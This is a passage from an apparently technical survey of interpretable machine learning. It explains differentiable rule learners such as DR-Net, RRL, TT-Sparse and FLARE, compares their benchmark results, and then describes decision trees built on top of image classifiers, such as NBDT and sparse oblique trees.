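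The output unit gives each rule a weight of 0 or 1, counts the rules with weight 1 that apply, and subtracts 0.5. If the result is above zero, the network predicts default. If two other units contain the rules "missed two or more payments" and "income below 30 thousand", those rules already cover all four defaulters. The rule for Dev is then unnecessary, and an output weight of 0 removes it.

Gradient descent rarely makes a weight exactly zero, so a rule could keep dozens of useless conditions. Qiao and colleagues therefore give each weight an on-off switch and train the probability that the switch is on. They also add a penalty to the loss for the expected number of rules plus the expected number of conditions in them. This sum is 3 + 4 = 7 with all three loan rules and 2 + 2 = 4 without the unnecessary one. Training alternates between the two layers, first improving the rules and then choosing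 among them.

On census data, DR-Net correctly predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year in 83.0% of cases. An ordinary six-layer network was right in 84.3% of cases, and RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995, in 81.7%. DR-Net used a total of 86 rules and conditions. On telescope data, DR-Net scored 84.4%, the ordinary network 87.1% and RIPPER 82.2%.

CART scored only 78.9% on the census data and 80.6% on the telescope data. But Qiao and colleagues let its trees grow up to 100 levels deep, which makes overfitting more likely, so this was a weak test of CART. In a later comparison that used tuned trees, CART did much better than DR-Net.

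### Why long rules stop learning

Wang and colleagues, whose rule sets appeared in the first section, compute "and" as a product:

T = [1 − w₁(1 − h₁)] × [1 − w₂(1 − h₂)] × …

Here hⱼ is how true condition j is, from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is its weight, also from 0 to 1. A condition with weight 0 contributes a factor of 1, which has no effect, and a condition with weight 1 contributes a factor of hⱼ. The product is an ordinary "and" when all the values are 0 or 1, and it is smooth in between, so it has a gradient everywhere.

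Multiplying many numbers below 1 gives a very small number, however. Ten conditions that are each 0.9 true give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. The gradient shrinks in the same way. For the weight of one condition it is

∂T/∂wⱼ = −(1 − hⱼ) × (product of the other factors)

If all the weights are 1, this is −0.1 × 0.9⁹ = −0.039 with ten conditions and −0.1 × 0.9⁹⁹ = −0.000003 with a hundred. Each step of gradient descent changes the weight about 13,000 times less with a hundred conditions than with ten.

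Training usually starts with every condition in every rule, though few finished rules have as many as a hundred. Wang and colleagues turn the 14 columns of the census data into 155 yes-or-no conditions, and 141 of these are false for any one person. If the weights start at random values between 0 and 1, the average product is 0.5¹⁴¹, which is less than 10⁻⁴². They start the weights between 0 and 0.1 instead, which raises the average to 0.95¹⁴¹, or about 0.0007. That is large enough to learn from.

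### The discretisation gap

After training, many weights still lie between 0 and 1, and someone has to round them to get readable rules. Rounding can change the model completely. Suppose a unit has four conditions, each with a weight of 0.4. When three of them are false, the unit outputs 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22, so it is nearly off. Rounding turns all four weights into 0, which leaves a rule with no conditions that applies to every case.

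The accuracy lost in this step is called the discretisation gap. Wang and colleagues measured it on 12 datasets using macro-F1. An outcome's F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of actual cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. If 90% of patients survive, a model that predicts survival for everyone has a macro-F1 of only 47 out of 100.

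The smooth networks' average macro-F1 fell from 84.4 to 47.3 after rounding. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the score fell from 100 to 34.

Wang and colleagues address this by rounding some of the weights during training. They pick a random subset, round it and hold it fixed while gradient descent adjusts the other weights. Then they restore the original values and pick a new subset. The network learns to work with most of its weights rounded, so rounding the rest at the end has little effect on its performance. On the dataset where they varied the share, rounding 70% to 90% of the weights at a time worked best. The rounded rules scored 87.0 on average, compared with 84.4 for CART and 86.8 for a random forest of 100 trees. They even scored higher than the smooth networks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to less overfitting.

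### Training crisp rules directly

Later rule learners mostly use one of three other methods. DR-Net uses the straight-through estimator, as GradTree does. Suppose a rule unit has a weight of 0.6 for "income below 30 thousand" and 0.3 for "missed two or more payments". None of the eight applicants meets both conditions. Ada has a low income but missed no payments, so y = 0.6 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.7, which the unit rounds down to 0. She defaulted, so the output should have been 1.

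As in GradTree, the gradient ignores the rounding. Lowering the weight for missed payments by 0.1 raises Ada's y by 0.1, so gradient descent lowers the weight. After three steps, the weight is zero, the condition drops out, and the rule "income below 30 thousand" applies to Ada. Qiao and colleagues set the gradient to zero when y is negative, so an applicant who is far from meeting a rule doesn't affect the rule. They found that this improved performance.

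Gradient grafting comes from RRL (Rule-based Representation Learner), which Wang and co-authors published in 2021. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, explain that it runs a crisp and a smooth version of the network side by side. Both use the same underlying weights θ, and each update combines a gradient from one version with a gradient from the other:

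θ ← θ − η · (∂L/∂crisp output) · (∂smooth output/∂θ)

Suppose that for Dev, who defaulted, the crisp version outputs 0 and the smooth version 0.65. With the squared error (output − 1)² as the loss, the gradient is −2 at the crisp output but only −0.7 at the smooth one. Grafting uses the −2 because the crisp rules will make the predictions. It then uses the smooth version to work out which weights to change. If the crisp output were already 1, the weights would not change, even with the smooth output still at 0.65.

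RRL also makes the gradient of a long "and" shrink more slowly as conditions are added. It differentiates 1/(1 − log T) instead of the product T. For a hundred conditions that are each 0.9 true, the derivative with respect to log T is 0.0075 instead of 0.00003. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried this in their own rule learner, and it made no significant difference. Their rules have at most three conditions, so the gradient shrinks little anyway.

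NeuRules, a learner of rule lists by Xu, Walter and Vreeken, starts with a smooth model and gradually sharpens it. A temperature t controls how sharp a question is, for example in the soft split from the first section:

1/(1 + e^−((x − τ)/t))

Ema earns 48 thousand, and the threshold τ is 50. At a temperature of 5, she meets the condition "income at least 50 thousand" to a degree of 0.40. At a temperature of 1 the degree is 0.12, and at 0.1 it is practically zero. During training, NeuRules lowers the temperature to sharpen its thresholds, its "and" units and the order of its rules. The gradients are useful at high temperatures, when the model isn't yet a rule list, but almost vanish at the low temperatures that make it one.

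Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez retrained five published learners with one another's training methods. One of the learners, RL-Net, is a 2023 neural network version of a rule list. The table gives the average macro-F1 on 42 datasets, with each learner's original method in bold.

| Learner | Straight-through | Grafting | Smooth training, crisp rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 31.1 | **66.8** | 58.8 |
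| RL-Net | **63.7** | 58.5 | 55.1 |
| DR-Net | **58.0** | 63.2 | 41.3 |
| GradTree | **60.7** | 59.6 | 57.1 |
| NeuRules | 59.6 | 62.9 | **64.0** |

No training method is best for every learner. With the straight-through estimator, RRL usually ended up predicting a single class, because its units have no slope at rounded weights. DR-Net is the only learner that clearly improved on both of the study's benchmarks, gaining about five points here with grafting. In Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's own learner, grafting and the straight-through estimator performed about equally well, while smooth training lost about eight points. The discretisation gap remains, but it is much smaller than the 37 points Wang and colleagues found without their remedy.

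### Turning truth tables into formulas

A rule unit doesn't have to compute a plain "and". Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026), in *TT-SPARSE*, use units that can compute many other combinations, and convert each one into a formula after training. A unit outputs 1 if

Σ wᵢxᵢ + b > 0

and may use only a few yes-or-no inputs. With k inputs there are 2ᵏ possible combinations, which is 64 for six inputs. A program can run the unit on all of them and record the results in a truth table, which describes the unit completely.

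Suppose a loan unit has weights of 2 for "missed two or more payments", 1 for "income below 30 thousand" and 0.6 for "income below 50 thousand", and b is −1.5.

| Missed two or more | Income below 30 | Income below 50 | Sum | Output | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | −1.5 | 0 | Farid, Hugo |
| no | no | yes | −0.9 | 0 | Carla, Ema |
| no | yes | no | −0.5 | 0 | none |
| no | yes | yes | 0.1 | 1 | Ada |
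| yes | no | no | 0.5 | 1 | Grace |
| yes | no | yes | 1.1 | 1 | Ben, Dev |
| yes | yes | no | 1.5 | 1 | none |
| yes | yes | yes | 2.1 | 1 | none |

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which engineers have used since the 1950s to simplify circuits, shortens this table. Grace's row and the row for Ben and Dev differ only in the last input and both have output 1, so the last input doesn't matter there. Merging such rows reduces the bottom four to "missed two or more payments". The algorithm then searches for the smallest set of merged rows that covers every row with output 1. The result is "missed two or more payments, or income below 30 thousand and below 50 thousand".

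The last condition is redundant, since anyone who earns less than 30 thousand also earns less than 50 thousand. The algorithm doesn't use that fact, so Soegeng and colleagues let it assign either output to any combination that never occurs in the training data. The algorithm then drops the last condition, which leaves the two-rule set from the first section.

This shortcut is harmless if the missing combinations are impossible, but it can cause errors if they are only rare. Suppose another unit outputs 1 for applicants who missed two or more payments, unless their income is below 30 thousand. None of the eight applicants has both problems, so the algorithm shortens the formula to "missed two or more payments". For a new applicant with both, the unit outputs 0 but the formula gives 1. With the shortcut, a formula is certain to match its unit only on combinations that occurred in training,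 although Soegeng and colleagues call their rules exact. Without the shortcut, the formula matches on every combination but is longer. Across 28 datasets, a unit with six inputs needed 19.2 conditions on average without the shortcut and 7.1 with it.

Each unit also has to choose its inputs. It gives every available input a score s and uses the k with the highest scores. For the gradient, this abrupt choice becomes a set of probabilities

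πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c)

where σ is the S-shaped curve from the soft trees, τ is a temperature and c makes the probabilities add up to k. If a unit has to choose two of three inputs with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and τ is 1, the probabilities are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45. Only the first two inputs affect the prediction, but the third one's score still receives a gradient, so it can replace one of them later.

A single unit of this kind can't compute "exactly one of these two conditions is true", because no choice of weights gives that truth table. Soegeng and colleagues report that this limitation doesn't matter in practice on tabular data. Their model assigns points to every rule and every original input and adds them up, like an additive model with rules among its terms, rather than joining the rules with "or".

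### The FLARE study

In a preprint dated November 2026, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compare most of these learners on the same data and introduce their own, FLARE (Fuzzy Learned-Antecedent Rule Evidence). FLARE also adds up points, but its conditions can be partly true. It divides each numerical column into seven overlapping labels, so a person aged 27 may be 0.92 "young" and 0.08 "young adult". A rule has up to three conditions, and its truth T is their product. The score for each class is

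s = b + w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + …

where b is a starting value and each w is the number of points for a rule. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

One small FLARE model for the census data has 35 rules. Positive points count towards a prediction that income is at most $50,000. The table shows how the model calculates its prediction for an unmarried 27-year-old woman with a master's degree who works 40 hours a week.

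| Rule | Points | Truth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −1.13 |
| Lives outside a family | +1.79 | 1.00 | +1.79 |
| Age is young | +1.13 | 0.92 | +1.04 |
| Young or younger, never married, and hours fairly high or lower | +0.87 | 0.92 | +0.80 |
| Postgraduate education | −0.73 | 1.00 | −0.73 |
| Female | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.33 |
| Hours are low or lower | +1.16 | 0.19 | +0.22 |
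| Age is young adult | +0.47 | 0.08 | +0.04 |
| The other 28 rules | | at most 0.10 | about +0.49 |
| Total | | | +2.85 |

The model predicts an income of at most $50,000. When rules are joined by "or", one rule that applies is enough to explain a prediction. But in this model, the 28 rules that hardly apply still add about half a point, which could decide a closer case.

The study uses 42 datasets from OpenML-CC18 and 38 classification tasks from TabArena, two public collections of tabular data. Seven datasets appear in both under the same name. On CC18, most methods had the same tuning budget of 30 settings or one hour for each training run. On TabArena, all methods used their default settings, and the scores for boosted trees, explainable boosting, random forests and logistic regression are TabArena's published results.

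| Model | CC18 (macro-F1) | TabArena, 30 yes-or-no tasks (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, three versions | 78.7–78.8 | 0.841–0.850 |
| Explainable boosting | 77.86 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | 77.80 | 0.828 |
| FLARE, full version | 77.67 | 0.825 |
| GRANDE | 76.17 | 0.823 |
| RuleFit | 74.40 | 0.817 |
| FLARE, 33 rules on average | 74.00 | 0.794 |
| Logistic regression | 73.72 | 0.817 |
| CART | 73.48 | 0.668 |
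| RRL | 69.99 | 0.767 |
| RIPPER | 66.59 | 0.654 |
| DR-Net | 66.08 | 0.628 |
| RL-Net | 65.89 | 0.692 |
| CORELS | 65.86 | 0.613 |
| NeuRules | 65.83 | 0.739 |
| GradTree | 62.16 | 0.698 |

On CC18, CART beats all five published learners that use gradients to find rules or a single tree. The closest, RRL, is 3.5 points behind. RIPPER, which is older than all five, beats four of them. The CART result is nearly the opposite of what Qiao and colleagues found when they compared DR-Net with CART on four datasets. One likely reason is that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tuned the depth of CART's trees in the new study. DR-Net also handles only two classes, so for tasks with more classes they had to train one network per class and combine the networks.

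The TabArena column is less fair to CART and some of the rule learners. A model that outputs only a class can't rank the cases within that class, which lowers its AUC. This affects DR-Net, RIPPER, CORELS and GradTree. It usually affects CART with default settings too, because CART grows its tree until nearly every leaf is pure.

Explainable boosting is the best readable model in both columns. Its lead over FLARE on CC18 is too small to be significant, but on TabArena it had the lower error in 37 of the 38 tasks. Its average rank on TabArena was also slightly better than XGBoost's and LightGBM's, and only CatBoost clearly beat it. Someone who wants an accurate, readable model for tabular data therefore has little reason to choose a neural rule learner over explainable boosting, unless they need explicit rules or want to train the model as part of a larger network.

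Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez test their own method here, and some of the competitors may be at a disadvantage. They wrote their own version of GradTree, adapted the code for NeuRules, and limited CORELS to 100,000 search steps, far fewer than it needed for the Broward data. The CORELS score in the table comes from searches that probably stopped before proving a rule list optimal, and CORELS finished only 34 of the 42 datasets.

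### What random rules can do

To find out why the older learners do badly, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez kept each learner's rules and fitted new weights to them with logistic regression. They also fitted weights to random rules of the same size. The scores are macro-F1 on CC18 with default settings, so they are lower than in the previous table.

| Learner | As published | Own rules, new weights | Random rules of the same size, new weights |
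|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.0 | 71.3 | 66.3 |
| RL-Net | 63.5 | 66.6 | 52.5 |
| GradTree | 60.8 | 61.5 | 51.8 |
| DR-Net | 57.9 | 59.5 | 51.2 |

New weights helped all four learners, although the gain for DR-Net may be due to chance. RRL gained more than four points with its rules unchanged, so part of its problem is how it weights them.

The study's most surprising claim is that random rules with fitted weights beat every published learner of this kind. The claim holds in two tests with many rules. Thirty random trees, with up to 960 leaves between them, scored 72.2, and a FLARE model with 100 random one-condition rules scored 71.3. Both beat even the tuned RRL, which scored 70.0. But when there are equally few rules, random ones do worse than those the learners find (last column of the table), so the learners' search does find useful rules. A large random collection can make up for the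 lack of a search because it is likely to include some good rules, and fitting the weights picks them out.

With one condition per rule, there are few possible rules to search. In FLARE, a dataset with 20 numerical columns has 20 × 7 = 140 possible conditions, and 100 random draws cover about half of them. Using every possible condition scored 74.2, slightly better than the 73.6 from searching for the best 100. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez classified scientific papers by the words they contain, with thousands of words as columns. Random rules almost never applied to a paper, and on one such dataset, the search raised accuracy from 45–52% to 71–73%.

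Accuracy is also weak evidence that the rules are right. In four artificial tasks where each class followed a known combination of conditions, FLARE predicted perfectly with and without the search. The model contained an exact copy of the true combination in 90% of cases with the search, compared with 42% for the random version without it. The random version predicted correctly using rules that mostly don't describe how the data was generated.

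Scores also depend on how the rules are combined. When Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez restricted each FLARE rule to contributing to only one class, scores on three datasets with more than two classes fell by 5 to 28 points. Using only the five strongest rules for each prediction lowered scores by about three points on average. This may help explain why rule-list learners such as RL-Net and NeuRules score low, because a single rule in a rule list decides each case.

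### How many rules the accuracy takes

FLARE's full version averages eight models of 120 rules each. Because all eight use the same labels and add up points, they merge into one model, and many of their 960 rules are duplicates or inactive. The table gives the average number of different rules that remain and the macro-F1 on CC18 with default settings.

| Models × rules in each | Different rules left | Macro-F1 |
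|---|---|---|
| 1 × 20 | 18 | 72.0 |
| 1 × 40 | 33 | 74.0 |
| 1 × 120 | 67 | 74.9 |
| 1 × 500 | 163 | 75.1 |
| 8 × 31 | 107 | 76.3 |
| 8 × 120 | 269 | 77.2 |

Tuning raises the last score to 77.7, which puts FLARE level with random forests. A single model hardly improves beyond 120 rules. Most of the remaining gain comes from averaging models trained on different parts of the data, which is also how a random forest improves on a single tree. But few people would work through 269 rules to check a prediction.

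The 33-rule version is the one a person might realistically read, and it scores 74.0, only half a point above CART. It is still compact, with 1.4 conditions per rule, whereas the tuned CART trees could have up to 32 levels. Its score rose to 75.1 with a different training method, which adds random noise to the choice of conditions so that training tries more of them for each rule. The same method didn't help the full version, probably because its eight models already explore different conditions.

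Some of the 35 census rules look doubtful. A very high capital gain lowers the score by 3.94 points, towards a high income, as one would expect. But a merely high capital gain raises it by 3.42 points, towards a low income, which is more than any other rule adds. Another rule concerns people from Scotland with little education and fairly high capital gains, and probably reflects a handful of people. A reader can spot such rules and question them, as a doctor could question the asthma rule. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez didn't test whether people understand the models, or whether the same rules appear when training starts from different random values. If the rules change from run to run, an explanation that cites one depends partly on chance.

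### TT-Sparse on 28 datasets

FLARE's comparison doesn't include TT-Sparse. Soegeng and colleagues tested TT-Sparse themselves on 28 datasets: 14 with two classes, 7 with more than two and 7 with a numerical outcome. Neither study is a neutral test, and Soegeng and colleagues disclose that they are all affiliated with Implicant, a company that sells products using TT-Sparse.

On the datasets with two classes, TT-Sparse had the best average rank among the readable models, at 1.5. RuleFit came next with 3.1, while NeuRules had 4.8, RRL 4.9 and RL-Net 7.9. TT-Sparse was also the best readable model on all seven datasets with more than two classes. For numerical outcomes, RuleFit did slightly better than TT-Sparse.

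Although their authors promote competing methods, both studies find that, among the older learners, RuleFit beats RRL, NeuRules and RL-Net. RuleFit, which dates from 2008, takes candidate rules from a collection of trees and fits a weight to each, rather than searching for rules by gradient descent. Its success is consistent with Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's finding about weights, as RuleFit adds up weighted rules, like TT-Sparse and FLARE.

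Soegeng and colleagues also compared TT-Sparse with TabM, a strong neural network for tabular data. On the COMPAS data, TT-Sparse reached an AUC of 0.730 with nine conditions, and TabM reached 0.731. TT-Sparse did better than TabM on 5 of the 14 two-class datasets, including those on heart disease and diabetes, but it was far behind on some other datasets. Its AUC for predicting forest type from map data was 0.855, compared with 0.980 for TabM, and it explained 70% of the variation in hourly bike rentals, compared with 95% for TabM.

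TT-Sparse's rules aren't always short, either. Soegeng and colleagues cite human-subject research as evidence that people can't make sense of a rule set with more than about 50 conditions. By their own count, the models in their main results exceed that limit on at least 20 of the 28 datasets. The model for the census data has 152 conditions. Smaller versions exist, but they are usually less accurate. The 33-rule version of FLARE has about 46 conditions, just under the limit. The full version has 269 rules with at least one condition each, so it has more than five times the limit.

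## Decision trees on top of image classifiers

The rule learners in the previous section start from columns that already have a clear meaning, such as age or capital gains. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 columns, each holding the brightness of one colour at one point. A tree could test whether the red value in the middle of the picture is above 120. A ginger cat may pass this test, as would a fire engine, while a black cat may fail. The ginger cat may also fail if it sits three pixels further left. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) reported that decision trees were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than neural networks on images, with the largest gap on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes.

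A convolutional network avoids this problem by applying the same small pattern detectors at every position, so a detector that responds to a pointed ear works wherever the ear is. Later layers combine the detectors' outputs into a feature vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The final layer has one weight vector for each class and uses it to compute the class's score as a weighted sum of the features. The network predicts the class with the highest score. Hybrid models keep the layers that compute the feature vector and use a decision tree to choose the class.

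### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind that post, builds the tree from the final layer's weights. If two classes have similar weight vectors, the network responds to similar features for both. A clustering algorithm therefore scales the vectors to the same length and repeatedly joins the most similar classes or groups until everything is in one group. Each merger becomes a node of the tree. The node's vector is the average of the weight vectors of all the classes below it.

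Here is an invented network with four classes and only two features. Its feature vector for a certain picture is (−0.1, 2).

| Class | Weight vector | Score for the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (2, 2) | 3.8 |
| Dog | (2, 0) | −0.2 |
| Car | (−3, 1) | 2.3 |
| Ship | (−1, 1) | 2.1 |

The vectors for car and ship point in the most similar directions, so the algorithm joins them first, then cat and dog, and finally the two pairs. The node for cat and dog gets the vector (2, 1), and the node for car and ship gets (−2, 1). Multiplied by the feature vector, they score 1.8 and 2.2, which the softmax converts into probabilities of 0.401 and 0.599. The same calculation at the next level compares cat with dog and car with ship. As in Frosst and Hinton's soft trees, the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path:

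| Class | First decision | Second decision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.401 | 0.982 | 0.394 |
| Dog | 0.401 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Car | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.329 |
| Ship | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.270 |

The tree predicts a cat because it multiplies the probabilities along every path, which lets a confident later decision outweigh a doubtful early one. If it followed only the more probable branch at each node, it would go to the vehicles and predict a car. However, the explanation for the cat prediction reads "animal, then cat", even though the first node gave vehicles the higher probability.

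That first decision looks odd, because the network's ordinary final layer gives the two animals a combined probability of 72%. The tree compares average scores, and this picture looks so little like a dog that the dog's score drags the animals' average down. Ordinary training only has to get the individual classes right, so it does nothing to keep these averages in order. Wan and colleagues therefore add a second term to the loss:

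L = β · CE(ordinary probabilities) + ω · CE(path probabilities)

CE is the cross-entropy, which for a single picture is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If the picture shows a cat, the ordinary term is −log 0.702 = 0.35 and the tree's term is −log 0.394 = 0.93. Almost all of the 0.93 comes from the first decision, so gradient descent mainly raises the animals' average. Early in training the weight vectors are still meaningless and the tree's term would only hinder learning, so ω starts at zero and grows, while β shrinks.

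Training with the extra term makes the tree much more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a tree taken from the ordinary weights of ResNet18, a standard image network, classified 61.9% of the pictures correctly. After training with the extra term, the tree classified 77.1% correctly, compared with 75.9% for the network itself. Accuracy also depends on the hierarchy. A tree that followed WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, scored 74.1%, and one built by applying a traditional splitting measure to the network's features scored 64.5%. WordNet places birds with cats because both are animals, but in photographs a bird often looks more like an aeroplane because both have sky around them.

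### Accuracy against the original networks

The first three rows of the table use WideResNet, a larger network, and the last uses EfficientNet. "One path" means the tree follows only the more probable branch.

| Dataset | Classes | Original network | Tree, all paths | Tree, one path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.62% | 97.55% | 97.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 82.09% | 82.97% | 82.21% |
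| TinyImageNet | 200 | 67.65% | 67.72% | 64.39% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 77.23% | 76.60% | not given |

The June 2020 blog post gave an earlier ImageNet result of 75.30%, within two points of the network. Both this result and the later one were well above the best earlier tree-based methods, which scored about 61%, although some of those methods used weaker networks.

The comparison with the original networks favors the tree, because those networks were trained without the extra loss. A WideResNet trained with the extra loss but using its ordinary final layer scored 82.87% on CIFAR-100, practically the same as the tree, and 68.51% on TinyImageNet, 0.8 points more than the tree. With ResNet18, the ordinary layer's lead on TinyImageNet was 2.3 points. The gains therefore seem to come from training with the extra loss rather than from the tree. Using the tree doesn't lower accuracy on the small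 datasets, but lowers it by a point or two on TinyImageNet. Following a single path, as most people expect a decision tree to do, lowers it by another three.

### What people made of the explanations

Wan and colleagues tested the explanations in three online surveys with pictures from CIFAR-10. They compared the tree's path with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected an ordinary network's prediction.

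In one survey, participants saw explanations for three pictures and had to pick the one that the model had misclassified, without seeing its final answer. Those who saw the tree's decisions, such as "animal (90%), mammal (95%)", picked correctly in 237 of 600 responses. Those who saw saliency maps and class probabilities did so in only 87. Guessing would give about 200 correct responses, so the tree helped a little, and the saliency maps seem to have steered people towards the wrong picture. Wan and colleagues describe the tree as nearly three times better than the saliency maps. One reason the tree didn't help more is that the survey hid its last decision, where about 37% of its mistakes happen.

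Another survey used pictures so blurred that people working alone named only 27% of them correctly. Wan and colleagues chose the pictures so that the tree and the network were each right in 30% of cases and both wrong in the other 40%. Participants saw the models' conflicting predictions, the tree's with its path and the network's with its saliency map. They agreed with the tree in 52% of responses and with the network in 28%. Wan and colleagues take this as an improvement in trust, but the tree was no more accurate than the network on these pictures, so its accuracy didn't justify the extra trust.

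The third survey had a similar result. It asked people which explanation they trusted, using only pictures on which the two models agreed. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree, and 73.5% did when the shared prediction was wrong. People evidently find a readable path persuasive, and in these experiments it persuaded them most when the prediction was wrong.

The path has a more convincing use in checking datasets. If a picture contains both a dog and a bird, most decisions on the path are nearly certain, but the one between dog and bird is not. Wan and colleagues searched ImageNet for pictures with this pattern. About half of the pictures they show contain two things that could each be the right label. A similar search using the ordinary network's probabilities found many pictures of a single obvious object, such as a banana or a bridge.

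### How a node gets the name "animal"

Clustering produces groups without names, so Wan and colleagues name each node after the most specific WordNet category that covers every class below it. For cat and dog, that is "mammal". Their software classifies one picture of a cat as animal (99.47%), chordate (99.20%), carnivore (99.42%) and cat (99.86%), and the product of these percentages is about 98%.

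The node labels play no part in training. A label such as "Animal" is a guess about what the node responds to, based on the classes below it. Wan and colleagues test the guess with pictures of classes absent from the training data. If the node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the node sent 80–95% of the unseen animals and vehicles they tried to the expected side.

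A larger test used ResNet18 and unseen classes from TinyImageNet. For the ordinary network, a prediction of any animal counted as "animal".

| Node | Unseen classes | Ordinary network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.1% | 74.8% |
| Placental or other vertebrate | 36 | 45.5% | 54.9% |
| Carnivore or hoofed animal | 19 | 51.4% | 67.8% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.3% | 77.8% |

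The first row is a fair comparison, and it suggests that the network learns something about animals in general from the extra loss. In the other rows the ordinary network is at a disadvantage, since it can also predict a class that belongs to neither side. A node with two children must choose one of them, so it would be right about half the time by chance if the two sides were equally common. Judged against that rate, the name "placental" describes its node poorly.

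Even a node that passes may respond to something other than what its name describes. When the network received pictures of the seashore, which was not one of its classes, it classified 88% of them as vehicles, mostly ships, although they showed blue water and no vehicles. A test with elephants and lorries wouldn't reveal this; somebody has to think of testing the seashore. In the CIFAR-100 tree, some nodes seem to separate pictures by a blue background or a cylindrical shape, which are not categories in a hierarchy of objects. On ImageNet, Wan and colleagues could find WordNet names for only some of the nodes. The names also depend on the network. A weaker network, with 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, produced a tree that grouped aeroplanes, cats and frogs together.

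A reader can learn even less about the feature vector from the names. In the worked example, the first node's scores are averages of the class scores, (3.8 − 0.2)/2 = 1.8 and (2.3 + 2.1)/2 = 2.2. The same is true in every neural-backed tree, because multiplying by an average vector gives the average of the separate products. Wan and colleagues' software therefore computes the whole path from the network's class scores, without using the feature vector.

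The explanation depends only on the class scores, so two networks with the same scores get the same explanation, even if one recognized the cat by its face and the other by the sofa under it. The path shows which groups of classes scored higher and where the scores were close. Given the ten scores, a person could simulate a ten-class tree, in Lipton's sense, in a few minutes, but the tree does not make the computation that produced those scores any less opaque.

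### Replacing the final layers with a sparse tree

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, apply the tree directly to the features. They start with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing. The network's convolutional layers produce 400 features, and a tree replaces the layers after them, which contain 59,134 weights and biases.

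Each node calculates a weighted sum, w · z + b, where z is the feature vector, as in a soft tree. But the decision is hard, so a picture goes left if the sum is at least zero and right otherwise. The tree is sparse, meaning that most of the weights are exactly zero, so a reader can ignore the features they multiply.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán train the tree with tree alternating optimization instead of gradient descent. This algorithm improves one node while holding the others fixed. Suppose a picture of a coat reaches a node whose left branch would label it a coat and whose right branch would label it a shirt. The node should send it left. If both branches would be right, or both wrong, the picture has no effect on this node's training. Training a node is therefore a binary classification problem, which logistic regression can approximately solve. The algorithm begins with the deepest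 nodes, works up to the top, and repeats. The labels are the original network's predictions, so the tree learns to imitate the layers it replaces.

A penalty on the weights keeps the tree sparse. For a node that n training pictures reach, it is

λ · n^α · Σ|wⱼ|

With α = 0, the penalty for using a feature is the same at every node. The top node receives all 60,000 pictures, so an additional feature can correct many more errors there than at lower nodes, and the top node ends up using many features. With α = 1, the penalty is proportional to the number of pictures that reach the node. The most accurate tree used α = 1 and λ = 0.001, and its top node used 122 features, compared with 341 in another tree with α = −0.25. If the penalty reduces all of a node's weights to zero, the node sends every picture the same way, and the algorithm removes the node.

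| Classifier on the 400 features | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Original final layers | about 1 point lower than the sparse tree | 59,134 parameters |
| Sparse tree | 11.7% | 11 decision nodes, 1,298 parameters |
| CART, one feature per question | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |
| Alternating optimization, one feature per question | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |

A tree that tests one feature at a time is enormous and makes twice as many mistakes as the sparse tree, so simple tests are evidently not enough, even with good features.

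The 11 nodes use between 32 and 219 features each. Separating bags from trainers takes 32, while separating coats from shirts takes 193, presumably because coats and shirts look so similar. To check by hand that a picture shows a bag, a reader might have to work through four nodes with 122, 143, 148 and 32 features, which takes 445 multiplications. That is possible but tedious, and the reader still wouldn't know what the features mean.

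Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán admit that this is difficult to find out, but they can show where each feature comes from, because a convolutional unit receives input from only a limited area of the picture, its receptive field. For each node they overlay the receptive fields of its features, giving more emphasis to features with larger weights. The map for the node that separates bags from trainers is brightest at the upper left, where a bag has a corner and a shoe has a gap. They then drew this corner onto a bag that lacked it and that both the network and the tree had classified as a shoe. Both now classified it as a bag. This is a single example, but it is better evidence than a name assigned from a dictionary because it tests a change in the picture itself.

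The tree is the classifier in the hybrid, but it is only a post-hoc explanation of the original network. An earlier paper on this approach, *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021), focused mainly on explaining the original network. It calls such a tree a microscope for observing a network, and trains it on the correct labels, not on the network's outputs.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán don't yet have a way to train the tree and the convolutional layers together, so their tree uses the features the original network learned. Wan and colleagues' loss, in contrast, changes the whole network to suit the tree. The new results are also for an easy dataset and a very small network, so they don't show that 11 nodes, or even 1,100, would be enough for ImageNet.

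### Versions for vision transformers

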